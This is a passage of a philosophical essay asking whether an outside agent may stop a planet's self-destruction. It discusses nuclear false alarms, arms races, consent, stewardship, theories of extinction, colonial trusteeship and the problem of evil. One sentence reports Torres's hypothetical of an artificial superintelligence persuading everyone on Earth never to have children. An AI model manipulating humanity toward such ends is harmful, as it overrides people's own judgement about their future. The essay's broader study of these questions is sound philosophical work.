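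The evidence supports pausing a civilisation's attempt to destroy itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, because we know we are liable to depression, we would all agree to short-term interventions to diagnose and try to treat it. Governments might similarly agree, in a calm year, to let someone hold back their missiles for a day if they ever tried to launch them in a panic. It would be much harder to get them to agree to a permanent block.

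### How free choices can add up to ruin

All of this assumes there is one person whose state of mind we can examine. A civilisation has no single mind, and its members can each choose freely and sensibly and still end up with something none of them wants.

Suppose our planet's two nuclear blocs, West and East, must each decide whether to build a new class of weapons. In each box of the table, the first number shows how well West does and the second shows how well East does, with higher numbers being better.

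| | East refrains | East builds |
|---|---|---|
| West refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| West builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If East refrains, West gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If East builds, West gets 2 by building and 1 by refraining. So West should build whatever East does, and the same reasoning applies to East. Both therefore build and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither bloc is mistaken about its own interests, and more intelligence wouldn't help them unless they also found a way to bind each other to refrain.

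The table leaves out the danger of a war that ruins the planet. Suppose the chance of such a war is 1 per cent each year once both blocs have built the weapons. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so ruin within the century is about 63 per cent likely. It becomes more likely than not after 69 years. But a leader who expects to hold office for five years faces a risk of only about 5 per cent, and will certainly be blamed if the other bloc pulls ahead. A succession of such leaders would expose the civilisation to the 63 per cent risk without anyone deciding to accept it.

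One might object that sensible blocs would include the danger in their payoffs. Suppose this lowered the value of both building from 2 to 0. A bloc that expected the other to build would then do better to refrain and get 1. But each would still prefer to be the only one that builds, so each would have a reason to appear unwilling to back down. If both commit to building before either gives way, each gets 0.

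It is hard to say whether an arms race meets Feinberg's conditions. Each government may be competent, calm and well informed. A bloc that builds because it expects the other to build is choosing the lesser of two evils, and Feinberg counts some forced choices of that kind as less voluntary. But in the original table, the bloc would also build if it expected the other to refrain, just to get 4 instead of 3, and nobody is forcing it to want that. So each bloc bears some responsibility for what it builds. It doesn't follow that the two blocs have chosen the result, because West can pick only a row and East only a column.

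An outsider who made both blocs refrain would give each of them a result it prefers. The blocs might even ask the outsider to lock up both arsenals, much as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Feinberg mentions Odysseus as someone who uses his autonomy to invite coercion in advance. Without such a request, the outsider has to guess the numbers in the table, and may guess wrong. Some people in each bloc may sincerely prefer a high risk of annihilation to any risk of living under the other bloc. They can accept the risk of annihilation for themselves, but the war would also kill their neighbours and people in countries outside both blocs.

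### The alarm of November 1979

A milder version of the false alarm has happened. On 9 November 1979, software for testing the computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, put a simulated Soviet attack on the live warning screens. The simulated attack also appeared at the command centres of the Pentagon and the US bomber force. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard.

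Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote a report on the incident for President Carter, and the White House official William Odom passed it on with a memorandum called *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. Within about a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They judged the attack false in less than six minutes. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. He admitted errors, but was reassured that people had been able to overrule the computer.

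Other accounts are less reassuring. A National Security Archive headline says NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, that an "attack was underway". Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, which contradicts Brown. Brown was close to the events, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for. In any case, the good outcome was partly luck. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that tensions between the two countries were low, so people were sceptical of the warning from the start. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have gone further in a serious crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

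Three more false alerts followed in May and June 1980, and the Pentagon blamed the June ones on a faulty 46-cent chip. Brown warned Carter that some other malfunction might one day cause another false alert. In the same autumn as the first alarm, Odom had argued against a plan to launch missiles quickly on an electronic warning. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack (National Security Archive, 2019).

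If a president had believed the screens and ordered retaliation, the choice would have fallen well short of voluntary in Feinberg's sense, because the belief would have been false and there would have been almost no time to check it. Robert Gates, a White House official who later became defence secretary, recalled in his memoirs that a president had three to seven minutes to give that order.

### Who could consent for a planet?

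Even if a civilisation faced a single clear decision about whether to end itself, with accurate information and plenty of time, somebody would still have to decide on its behalf.

A government can sign treaties and declare wars on its citizens' behalf, but that doesn't make its decision to destroy their civilisation their own choice. Mill thought that nobody should be free to do as he likes in acting for someone else, under the pretext that the other person's affairs are his own. He was writing about husbands and fathers, but the principle applies to governments too. A solicitor may settle a client's lawsuit, but may not agree to the client's death. Similarly, an election may authorise a government to raise taxes or close a hospital, but the voters weren't choosing whether to go extinct.

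A referendum would give people a say in whether their civilisation destroys itself, but a majority vote would not make the decision everyone's choice. Mill thought "self-government" a misleading word because it means the government of each person by all the rest. In practice, he argued, the will of the people is the will of the largest or most active part of them, or of those who manage to pass for the majority. If 60 per cent of a planet votes to end it by force, the other 40 per cent will die without having chosen to.

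Mill allows any number of people to arrange, by mutual agreement, things that concern them jointly and nobody else, as long as none of them changes their mind. A group therefore has the freedom of a single person only if all its members agree and go on agreeing. No ordinary civilisation could meet this standard, because so many of its people are children. Mill leaves children out of his doctrine of liberty, since they need protection against their own actions as well as other people's. A baby can't consent to extinction, and parents who consent on its behalf are treating it as a part of themselves.

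Defenders of collective decisions can reply that requiring unanimity would make politics impossible. Hardly any collective decision is unanimous, and if one objector could block a decision, no country could raise a tax, build a railway or settle which side of the road to drive on. Pacifists pay taxes that fund armies, and young children live under constitutions they were never asked about. Anyone who accepts all this needs a reason to demand unanimity for decisions that lead to extinction.

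Extinction can't be undone. People who lose a vote on taxes can campaign to reverse it, move abroad, or win the next vote on something else. These options are much of what makes it fair to hold them to the result, and extinction removes them all. It also ends voting, much as the person in Mill's example who sells himself into slavery uses his liberty to give it up. If one person's choice must be more voluntary when the harm is harder to reverse, it seems reasonable to require more than a bare majority when a group makes such a choice. Many constitutions already do something similar by letting a bare majority pass a budget but requiring a larger one to amend the constitution.

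But irreversibility can't be the whole reason, because ordinary political decisions often cause permanent losses. A parliament may vote by a narrow margin to build a dam that will permanently flood a valley. The villagers who live there are entitled to new houses, but most of us don't think each of them has a veto. A higher speed limit will kill some of the people who voted against it, though nobody knows which ones. In these cases the survivors get something in return, and the losers may share in it or receive compensation. When a majority destroys its planet by force, nobody is left to benefit or be compensated. The majority might say it is sparing everyone future suffering, but that hardly justifies killing people who would rather live.

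A veto also does unusually little harm here. Normally a veto lets one stubborn person deny everybody else something they need, but people who refuse to die in a collective suicide are only asking the others not to kill them, which they could ask of any majority on any subject. No referendum could authorise the killing of one innocent citizen, and it would be odd if a referendum could authorise the killing of all of them. The ordinary right not to be killed therefore gives each dissenter a veto over a violent ending, without a special rule that collective decisions about extinction must be unanimous. It also protects children, even though they didn't vote.

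This reasoning is harder to apply to risks. Almost any large policy, including doing nothing, carries some tiny chance of ending a civilisation. If everyone could veto every such chance, a planet could not open a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses or close one that makes vaccines. For risks we need something more like the questions Feinberg asks about a single person: how likely and how serious the harm is, how important the goal is, how likely the risk is to achieve it, and whether there is a safer way. A one-in-a-billion chance of disaster might be acceptable in curing malaria, but a 1 per cent yearly chance of ruin is very hard to justify, especially when the blocs take it for an advantage that disappears once both have it.

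### The four cases

If a civilisation hasn't chosen its own destruction, an outside agent considering a rescue doesn't have to worry about overriding what the civilisation wanted for itself. That alone doesn't mean the agent should step in, because it still has to consider the effects of the rescue.

The president who launches after a false alarm is like Feinberg's man who mistakes arsenic for table salt. The president meant to answer an attack, and there was no attack. Someone could reply that the planet made the real choice years earlier, when it decided to keep its missiles ready to launch within minutes, knowing that accidents were possible. On this view the planet gambled voluntarily and lost. Feinberg notes that if a false belief about the consequences always made a choice involuntary, only winners could have gambled voluntarily. But a few officials placed the bet with everyone's lives,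 including those of citizens who had protested against it for decades. The public may not have known the odds very well either. After a false warning in 1979, sources told the *New York Times* that it had not been urgent enough to notify top officials, although the president's command aircraft had taken off because of it.

In the imposed war, the government's choice could meet all of Feinberg's conditions. Its members may have deliberated calmly for months with excellent information. That makes them more guilty, but it doesn't make the war the choice of the people they kill. Most people on the planet oppose the war, and even a majority in favour couldn't have authorised it.

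Slow ruin is a harder case, because people understand the facts, nobody is coercing them, and they have had two centuries to think. If they vote against every limit on fishing and burning fuel, an observer might reasonably conclude that they prefer the fish and the fuel to avoiding ruin. The agent can't treat their choice as involuntary just because it shows weakness of will. Feinberg thinks a smoker who lights another cigarette against his own better judgement may be acting voluntarily.

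The better explanation is that slow ruin resembles the arms race, but with billions of players. Each person decides only how much fish to catch and fuel to burn, and one person's restraint saves almost nothing. Votes are better evidence of what people want than purchases are, because a law restrains everyone in the country at once. But a country that limits its own catch may only leave more fish for its neighbours, so its citizens could vote against the limit while wishing that everyone would stop. To learn what they want, the agent would have to see how they vote on a limit that binds the whole planet. If nearly all of them understood the danger and still voted against that limit, they would be much more like Feinberg's adventurer. Even then, they would also be taking the risk for their children, anyone who voted the other way, and people not yet born.

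The agreed ending does much better. Everyone has decided freely and with good information, and nobody kills anybody. Children who are alive when the others decide will live out their lives. The agreement can also be a continuing one, as Mill required, because people can reconsider for as long as they are able to have children, and today's toddlers can decide for themselves in twenty years. The civilisation would therefore have about forty years to change course. If the decision came from a passing despair, like many of the intentions in the suicide studies, that despair would have time to lift.

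The agent should still be suspicious, since several billion people hardly ever agree about anything. Their agreement suggests that something has influenced them all, perhaps propaganda, grief after a disaster, or a drug in the water like the one in Walzer's example. The agent could look for such a cause and check that anyone who wants a child may have one without punishment. Some people might decide against having a child only because they don't want to raise one on an emptying planet. This pressure is real and grows over the years, but it comes from other people's free choices rather than from coercion. If the agent finds nothing worse, it can't defend intervention by saying that these people don't really want what they have chosen. It would have to argue that the decision was not theirs alone to make.

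## Stewardship and the authority to end a civilisation

An outsider who wants to stop the childless planet from ending itself has to say who else has a stake in the decision. The usual answer appeals to stewardship, the idea that the living don't own their civilisation. They received it from the dead and hold it for people not yet born, so they may use it but have no authority to destroy it.

### The orchard

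Stewardship resembles a legal trust. Suppose a widow leaves an orchard to her brother to look after for her grandchildren. The brother is the trustee, the grandchildren are the beneficiaries, and the orchard is the trust property. He may prune the trees, sell the fruit, and replace an old plum tree with something better. If he sells the orchard to pay his gambling debts, or burns it down because he is tired of looking after it, he commits a breach of trust, even though the deeds are in his name. A court can order him to repay the money and can replace him as trustee.

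The living are a civilisation's trustees, and the property includes the soil, the climate, the libraries, the laws and everything anyone has learned. The living also benefit from it, so they are more like a daughter than like the brother. The daughter may live in the family house until she dies, when it passes to her children. She can repaint it or knock through a wall, but she can't strip the lead from the roof and sell it.

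English trust law has a close parallel to the agreed ending. Since a case in 1841, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to everything in a trust can agree to end the trust and divide its property, whatever the person who set it up intended. If children not yet born may also be entitled, a court has to consent for them, and it normally does so only if the change benefits them. The agreement of every living person is therefore not always enough, and a believer in stewardship would say the same about the childless planet.

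But a trust for grandchildren doesn't oblige anybody to have any. If the widow's children all stay childless, the orchard goes to whoever is next in line, and nobody has breached the trust. Feinberg took a similar view of future generations in a passage quoted in *On the Outcry of Mute Things* (Tiarsmith, 2013), a dissertation on whether we must keep humanity going. He wrote that future people are sure to have interests once they come into being, but that they have no interest in simply coming into being.

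Tiarsmith thinks that views like this lead to a paradox. We would fail future people if we left them a depleted planet, but we would fail nobody if we depleted it so thoroughly that no future people came along. The paradox is less serious than it looks. The duty to feed a dog falls only on people who have one, so someone who never gets a dog hasn't dodged it. Going from a damaged planet to an empty one would also usually take several generations, and the people who grew up in that time would have a serious complaint.

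The trust is therefore a good model for slow ruin, where children are born every year for two centuries and inherit fewer and fewer fish. Derek Parfit raised a difficulty even here. Large policies affect who has children together and when they conceive, so after a century or two a wasteful policy will have produced different people from those a thrifty one would have produced. It is hard to see how they can complain about a policy without which they would never have existed. A trust handles this fairly well, because its terms can identify the beneficiaries by description. If the brother wrongly auctions the orchard, and the widow's son meets his future wife at the auction, their daughter owes her existence to the breach. The brother still owes her an orchard, because she is still a grandchild.

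### The dead, the living and the unborn

John Locke gave stewardship of one's own life a religious basis in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Before there are any governments, he wrote, people may do as they like with themselves and their possessions, but they may not destroy themselves, because God made them and they belong to God, who decides how long they should last. Locke concluded that people can't give a parliament the right to destroy them, since nobody can hand over a power they don't have. He thought a legislature has only a "fiduciary" power, held on trust for certain purposes, and that the people may remove it if it betrays that trust.

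An outside agent could use this argument against the government in the imposed war, which has plainly exceeded any power its citizens could have given it. The argument applies less well to the agreed ending. Locke condemned suicide, but people who have no children aren't destroying themselves. His reason for condemning it also depends on God owning people. Without a divine owner, people seem to belong to themselves, and if there is one, the agent would need some sign that God had appointed it to act on his behalf. Locke thought that when rulers are accused of breaking their trust, the people who gave it to them should judge.

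Edmund Burke put more weight on the ties between generations. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he attacked the revolutionaries for treating their country as theirs to remake. He wrote that the living are only "temporary possessors and life-renters" and must not "commit waste on the inheritance". (Waste is the legal term for damage a tenant does to property that will pass to someone else.) He described society as a partnership in science, art and virtue. Because no single generation can achieve its aims, the partnership includes the dead and the unborn. Walzer's metaphor of a contract among the generations comes from this passage.

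Most of Burke's partners can't speak, so someone living has to speak for them, as Burke did in 1790. Thomas Paine replied the next year that the dead have no business governing the living, and that each generation must be as free to act for itself as those before it. That seems to permit the childless planet's choice, but Paine also wrote that no generation owns the generations that follow, so neither side can fully claim him. He was objecting to people who bind their descendants, and it is hard to tell what he would have said about people who decide not to have any.

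Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, applied the idea of the partnership to nuclear war in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). A nuclear war might kill everyone alive, and it would also prevent future generations from being born, which Schell called a second death. He recognised that people can't suffer from never being born. Part of his answer was that the living suffer instead. They share what Hannah Arendt had called a common world, which people enter at birth and leave behind at death, and much of what they do makes sense only if that world continues. Someone who plants an oak, edits a dictionary or looks for a cure that may take eighty years expects that people will be alive to enjoy the result.

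This part of Schell's answer is strong for people who live under the threat of an ending they don't want. It is weaker for the childless planet, where people want the ending and have presumably stopped planting trees for later generations. Whether they would be content is a psychological question, but if they were, this argument would give them no reason to change their minds.

### Jonas's argument

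In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) argued that people have a duty to keep humanity in existence. Older moral theories told people how to treat one another and assumed that there would be people. Now that technology can end human life, Jonas thought, people must also protect humanity's existence, because it is "the very premise of all obligation". Kant's ethics can't supply this duty, because it tests whether everyone could act on a principle without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in the thought that humanity will one day end. So Jonas proposed a new imperative: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He meant it to hold even if unhappiness outweighed happiness for ever. He also wondered whether the whole living world had become "a human trust". But he had no proof to offer, and near the end of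 the essay he admitted that he was stuck.

He tried to supply the proof in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979. In Tiarsmith's reconstruction, it goes roughly like this:

1. Whatever is good in itself ought to exist.
2. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself.
3. Human beings have this capacity, and have it in its highest form because they can choose their own purposes.
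4. So there ought to be human beings.
5. When something that ought to exist comes under a person's power, that person has a duty to preserve it.
6. Technology has put the future existence of humanity under the power of people now alive.
7. So people now alive have a duty to preserve humanity.

Something is good in itself if its value doesn't depend on what it leads to or on anybody's wanting it. Money isn't, because we would have no reason to value it if we stopped wanting what it buys. Jonas knew he couldn't strictly prove that the capacity for purposes is good in itself, but he thought people who deny it contradict themselves. For example, somebody who seeks nirvana as a release from all striving has made that release a purpose.

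In *Responsibility*, Chernilo (2017) writes that Jonas drew the link between power and duty from parenthood, treating the care of offspring as the original case of responsibility. A father has duties to his newborn because it is in his power, even though the baby has promised nothing in return. Jonas could therefore argue, without ascribing rights to people who don't exist yet, that we must keep humanity going. He could also avoid Parfit's puzzle about who those people will be.

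Jonas held that an individual may have a right to commit suicide, at least in some circumstances, but that humanity never does. This fits his premises, because the capacity for purposes carries on in other people after one person dies, but not after the last person dies.

Tiarsmith points out that childlessness raises the same tension. Each person may decide not to have children, but if humanity must continue, not everyone can decide this at once, and it is hard to say when a duty that belongs to the whole species becomes an individual's. The question hardly comes up with billions of people alive, but on the childless planet everyone faces it, and it becomes more pressing each year. If nobody else had children, the last fertile couple would bear the entire duty, and it is strange that they would owe this because of other people's decisions.

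### Where the proof breaks down

Most critics object that Jonas derives an "ought" from an "is". We can't infer how things ought to be from how they are unless we add a value. For example, we can't decide whether to cut back ivy just from knowing that it climbs walls. Jonas answered that this rule holds only for people who already treat nature as having no value, as physicists do. A hare that runs from a fox shows that its life matters to it, so there was value in the world long before anyone had theories about value.

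Tiarsmith replies that the problem remains even if we accept that living things have purposes. The capacity to choose a purpose makes both good and evil actions possible, a nurse's as well as a poisoner's, so it may be valuable only as a means to the good ones. In that case, we can't infer that it ought to exist for its own sake. The proof may also apply too widely, because if every creature that strives to stay alive is good in itself, we would seem to have duties to every rat and nettle in our power. Jonas accepted some of this, since he thought we should save the great whales for their own sake, but he ranked human purposes above all others.

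His argument about nirvana is no stronger, because people can aim to bring their own purposes to an end without contradicting themselves. The doctors who eradicated smallpox, for example, were working towards a world with no work for smallpox doctors.

Chernilo is broadly sympathetic but finds something naive and even troubling in Jonas's direct appeal to nature. He also quotes a concession that somewhat weakens Jonas's argument. Jonas wrote that there could have been no commandment to invent human beings, but that humanity, once here by blind chance, is committed to continuing. But if whatever is good in itself ought to exist, an alien who passed the lifeless Earth with the means to start human life would presumably have had a reason to do it. And if nobody had such a reason, it isn't clear why humans, having come to exist by chance, would be wrong to choose extinction.

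Tiarsmith would replace Jonas's theory of nature with an argument about ethics. A moral principle that is objectively valid must be valid tomorrow as well as today. If its supporters say they don't mind whether anyone is around tomorrow to follow it, they are treating morality as a matter of taste, which gives nobody a reason to obey it now. So any moral theory worth following must require us to act in ways "compatible with the permanence of ethics". Human beings can act ethically, so we must not cause their extinction.

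The philosopher Jan Narveson, the target here, held that we may prefer a universe with people in it but have no moral reason to. He compared this to our duty to keep promises, which doesn't require us to make as many as possible so that we have more to keep.

Narveson's argument seems stronger. A principle can be valid at all times without requiring that somebody always exist to follow it, just as the rule against cheating at chess would remain valid if everybody gave up chess. A further difficulty in our case is that the outside agent is benevolent and can presumably act ethically too, so ethics would outlast the planet. Tiarsmith allows for other rational beings and answers that ethical conduct is valuable, and worth preserving, wherever it occurs. That may well be true, but it is a separate claim about what has value, much like the one Jonas couldn't prove, and it doesn't follow from the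 validity of a moral principle alone.

### When nobody suffers and everyone agrees

The failure of these two proofs doesn't show that the agreed ending is harmless. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views on extinction by distinguishing going extinct, a process that may involve suffering and early death, from being extinct, the condition that follows. On "equivalence" views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process, so an ending without suffering or early death isn't bad. On "further-loss" views, including Sidgwick's, the empty world is also bad because of everything it lacks, so even a gentle and unanimous ending may be a disaster. "Pro-extinctionists" think an empty world would be better than a continuing one, though most of them would forbid killing anybody to bring it about.

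Some pro-extinctionists are stewards of a sort. Members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement want people to stop having children for the sake of the rest of nature. If the biosphere is what the living hold in trust, the people of the childless planet may be model trustees.

Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, also imagines an artificial superintelligence that persuades everyone on Earth that being born is always a harm. If it used good arguments and no coercion, and everyone then chose not to have children, equivalence theorists would presumably not object to the result.

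Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar verdict from contractualism in *What's wrong with human extinction?*. On this theory, roughly, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four things that might make extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer or die, and cause them psychological trauma. Contractualists can object only to the suffering, deaths and trauma. The agreed ending is therefore wrong only if it harms somebody who is alive.

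A decision to stop having children might give the youngest people alive grounds to object. A girl who is three when the adults decide could be among the last hundred people on the planet at ninety, with a robot to look after her but no human company, and she never agreed to that. David Benatar, the best-known living defender of the view that it is a harm to be born, thinks the last generation's misery might justify creating some new people, so that the population shrinks in stages. But if nobody is willing to have children, the agent could provide the girl with younger company only by forcing women to bear them. Those women would have a far stronger objection to that policy than she would have to being lonely.

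Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that nothing in contractualism rules out giving weight to people who will exist only if we create them. They think Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, who both set such people aside, need a further argument for doing so. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right, contractualists can't judge whether the childless planet does wrong until they work out how much the complaint of a merely possible person counts against that of a real person who doesn't want to be pregnant.

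In another 2020 paper, *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, the same two philosophers considered a humanity that unanimously decides to end itself, and argued that this would wrong some of the dead. Earlier people gave up their livelihoods and sometimes their lives for posterity, and those sacrifices become less worthwhile if posterity ends itself. Finneron-Burns replied in 2022 that it is unclear what it takes to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. A soldier who died repelling an invasion still saved her neighbours and the four generations of their descendants who lived in freedom, even if the fifth generation has no children. The original argument is stronger for people whose work is useful only once it is finished, such as a mason who spent thirty years on a cathedral that still has no roof.

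Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, builds on the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's remark that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because some of its long-term endeavours are incomplete. Knutzen distinguishes endeavours that people can only keep up from those with a goal they can approach. Art is probably the first kind. Picasso reportedly said, after seeing the Lascaux cave paintings, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. No physicist could say that, because physicists have got closer to their goal of understanding nature. Science is a shared project of many generations, and if it stops, their magnificent joint achievement will never happen. Knutzen thinks this would be a loss even if a finished science made nobody happier. The need to feed the hungry may be more urgent, but it is a reason to feed whoever exists, not to produce more people.

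On this account, the agreed ending is regrettable in some respect even though everyone consents to it, but Knutzen leaves open how much weight such reasons carry. A runner who drops out of a relay lets down the team, but here the whole team has agreed to stop. The reason to continue would also expire once the work was done. A people could quickly finish its physics, for example, and physics would then give it no reason to go on.

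Frick's reason does not expire in this way. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argued that humanity has "final value", or value for its own sake, because of its capacities for language, reason, morality and art, and its sense of its own history. People respond to this kind of value by cherishing and protecting what has it, without necessarily wanting more of it. Frick can therefore want humanity to last without wanting it to be large.

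Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, asks what exactly Frick wants us to cherish. If it is individual humans, we could cherish every one of them and still let the last one die of old age. If it is humanity as a whole, then humanity is more like a forest, where somebody has to plant new trees as the old ones die, than like the Great Sphinx, which we can look after without building another. Frick can surely accept this comparison, since a forester who replaces dead trees doesn't have to cover the whole county with them. But unlike a forester, nobody on the childless planet can replace those who die unless somebody else agrees to bear and raise a child.

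Frick also says that humanity's value is a reason for it to survive in a flourishing state, not just to "grimly soldier on". If an outsider forced a generation to have children, that generation would not be flourishing, though its grandchildren might be. So Frick has a reason to regret the agreed ending and to argue with the people who choose it, but that reason is a much less secure defence of forcing them to have children.

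### Wrong, unauthorised and open to interference

Even if the critics of the agreed ending are right that it is wrong, the people of the childless planet may still have the authority to choose it. The man who spitefully refused to visit his dying brother did wrong, but the decision was still his.

Anyone who argues that the people lack authority to end their civilisation has to show that the decision belonged partly to others, and the only candidates are the dead and the unborn. The dead may have hoped for descendants, but a man who leaves his granddaughter the family silver doesn't acquire a right that she produce an heir. If everybody keeps to the agreement, the unborn will never exist, so the living can't have failed them. Stewardship gives the living good reason not to ruin what others will inherit, but it is a weak basis for saying that they must have children to inherit it.

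Even if a civilisation lacks the authority to end itself, an outsider may not be entitled to stop it. In 1852 an English judge ruled on the case of Johanna Wagner, a soprano who had promised to sing at one London theatre and then signed with another. She had no right to break her contract, and the judge forbade her to sing for the rival, but he accepted that he couldn't make her sing for the first theatre. It is hard to believe that a broken trust with the unborn entitles an outsider to make a woman pregnant when a broken promise doesn't even entitle a court to make her sing.

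The scale of the force would be enormous. A planet of three billion people with an average lifespan of seventy-five years would need about forty million births a year to keep its population steady. Even a remnant of ten million would need more than 130,000. As long as nobody volunteered, every one of those births would have to be forced, and the coercion would have to continue into the next generation if the children grew up to agree with their parents.

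A cleverer agent could use artificial wombs and raise the children itself. That would spare women the pregnancies, but the agent would still have to take eggs and sperm from people who had refused to have children. The children would have the planet's genes, but they might learn its culture from an alien. If the agent only wants there to be many happy lives, it could raise happy creatures of another kind on an empty planet and leave these people in peace. So total happiness, which looked like the strongest reason to press Vinding's button, is a poor reason to press it here. Only somebody who cares about this civilisation in particular, as Frick and Knutzen might, has a reason to insist that these people have descendants.

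Tiarsmith recognises that a duty to preserve humanity could easily become an excuse for cruelty. If Nation Z were endangering everyone's future and its neighbours were entitled to stop it, one might propose diplomatic pressure, another sanctions, and a third the slaughter of Nation Z's whole population. All three would protect humanity's future, so rejecting the slaughter requires a moral principle other than the duty to protect that future. However, Tiarsmith thinks an oppressive means would be legitimate if it were the only one left for saving humanity, but worries that every tyrant would claim to be in that position.

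On the childless planet, force might be the only means left, so this reasoning seems to permit it. But Tiarsmith wants humanity preserved because people can freely choose their ends and act ethically, and an agent that treats them as breeding stock attacks that freedom. Tiarsmith also wonders whether humanity would be worth saving if it could survive only under perpetual oppression.

An outsider can have a right to interfere even when the person it stops has done nothing wrong and has the authority to act. In the false alarm, the president may have been blameless and may have had full legal authority to launch. The agent could still be right to disable the missiles, because otherwise they would kill people who had not agreed to die.

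### A sacred trust of civilisation

The outside agent might argue more directly that it is itself the planet's steward. The League of Nations made a similar claim after the First World War. Its Covenant described the inhabitants of colonies and territories taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire as "not yet able to stand by themselves", and called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilisation". The League gave the job of looking after them to "advanced nations" such as Britain, France, Belgium and Japan. This mandate system could put a whole people in the position of a child with a guardian, rather like the peoples whom Mill had called barbarians.

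The arrangement had the parts of a trust, but the trustees controlled most of them. The victors of the war chose the trustees, mostly from among themselves. They and the League judged when a people was ready to govern itself. The inhabitants could petition the League, but only through the government they were complaining about.

Australia governed the small Pacific island of Nauru in trust, on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand, and the three countries mined the island's phosphate to fertilise their own farms. By the time Nauru became independent in 1968, they had stripped about a third of it down to pinnacles of coral.

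The agent can reply that it wants nothing from the planet, but the people there can't see its motives. They have only its word, and the colonial powers gave their word too. In 1783, when Burke attacked the East India Company's rule in India, he told Parliament that all political power over others is a trust, and that a trust requires the trustee to answer for how it is used. The Company answered to Parliament, however badly, and the mandatory powers sent annual reports to the League of Nations. An agent that nobody on the planet can question, sue or dismiss is a ruler rather than a trustee in Burke's sense, even if its intentions are good.

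The colonial record is a reason to distrust people who appoint themselves as stewards, but it doesn't discredit the idea of a trust. Colonial governments used that idea to excuse themselves, but Burke used it against an empire, and it gave their victims a way to hold them to account once there was a court that would hear them. Nauru sued Australia at the International Court of Justice in 1989 for breaching its duties as a trustee, and won a settlement of more than A$100 million in 1993.

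It also matters who is the steward of what. When a civilisation looks after its own future, the living adults are the trustees and later generations are the beneficiaries, but if an outsider claims to look after the civilisation, those adults become beneficiaries too, and the outsider decides what is good for them. Having duties to their grandchildren doesn't make them wards. If the brother neglects the orchard, a neighbour may put out a fire there or report him to the court, but noticing the neglect doesn't make the neighbour the trustee, still less the brother's guardian.

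The outsider has its best claim when a civilisation is ruining itself slowly. It could then say that it is protecting later generations from trustees who are wasting their inheritance, without claiming to be anyone's guardian. Those generations will exist, and they can't defend themselves. "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless," Jonas wrote, and elected governments answer only to people who are alive. An agent that kept a fleet from emptying the last good fishery would be acting for children who will be born and will need food. That is a better claim than the mandatory powers had, though the children's parents could still ask who had appointed it.

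## Whether the power to prevent a catastrophe creates a duty to do so

An outside agent that nobody appointed might still do wrong by standing by while a planet destroys itself. The long debate about why a good God would permit the worst things people do includes possible reasons for such an agent to hold back, but the objections to those reasons suggest that it may have a duty to act.

### Why a good God might hold back

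In 1955 J. L. Mackie argued that if God were both wholly good and all-powerful, there would be no evil. Alvin Plantinga answered with the free-will defence, which holds that even an all-powerful God may be unable to create free people and also guarantee that they never do wrong. *God, Moral Requirements, and the Limits of Freedom* (Ekstrom, 2021) quotes Plantinga's definition of freedom, under which a person is free to do something only if no earlier conditions or laws of nature settle whether they will do it. If God settled that a man would always tell the truth, the man would not be free to lie, and Plantinga would not count his honesty as moral goodness.

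John Hick gave a different reason in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He thought God made people immature on purpose so that they could develop good characters through their own choices, a process he called "soul-making". To show why this requires danger, Hick imagined a world in which nobody could get hurt. A murderer's knife would turn to paper, and a climber who fell would float to the ground. Nobody there could be brave or generous, because nobody would ever be at risk or in need.

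An outside agent could give the same two reasons for not intervening: peace is worth more among people who were able to choose war, and a civilisation matures by getting itself out of trouble, much as Mill thought that peoples learn to be free by fighting for their freedom. But a civilisation doesn't mature if its troubles destroy it. Hick could reply that soul-making continues after death, but the agent has no assurance that it does.

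Maitzen, in *Reply to Sterba*, also questions how much soul-making can excuse. Soul-making is good when it strengthens qualities such as compassion, forbearance and courage. But these are mostly good ways of responding to trouble, which doesn't make the trouble worth having, just as the chance for firefighters to practise courage doesn't justify setting fire to an occupied house.

### Sterba's three requirements

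James Sterba spent twelve years in a religious order and most of his career in political philosophy, and he offers to give up his atheism if anyone can refute his argument. Sterba, in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?*, starts from the Pauline Principle, named after St Paul, that we should never do evil so that good may come of it. The principle has exceptions, since most of us would step on a stranger's foot to get off a train in time. So he draws out of it three narrower requirements that he thinks have none. They concern the horrendous consequences of immoral actions, such as murder, torture and slavery:

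1. Prevent such consequences when you can easily do so without violating anyone's rights.
2. Do not permit them merely to give people goods that they would morally prefer not to have.
3. Do not permit them in order to give people goods they have no right to, when there are countless unobjectionable ways of providing those goods.

Sterba argues that these requirements rule out every good for which God might permit such an evil. He divides goods into four kinds, according to whether people have a right to them and whether they depend on somebody's wrongdoing, and applies one of his requirements to each kind.

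| | Doesn't depend on wrongdoing | Depends on wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
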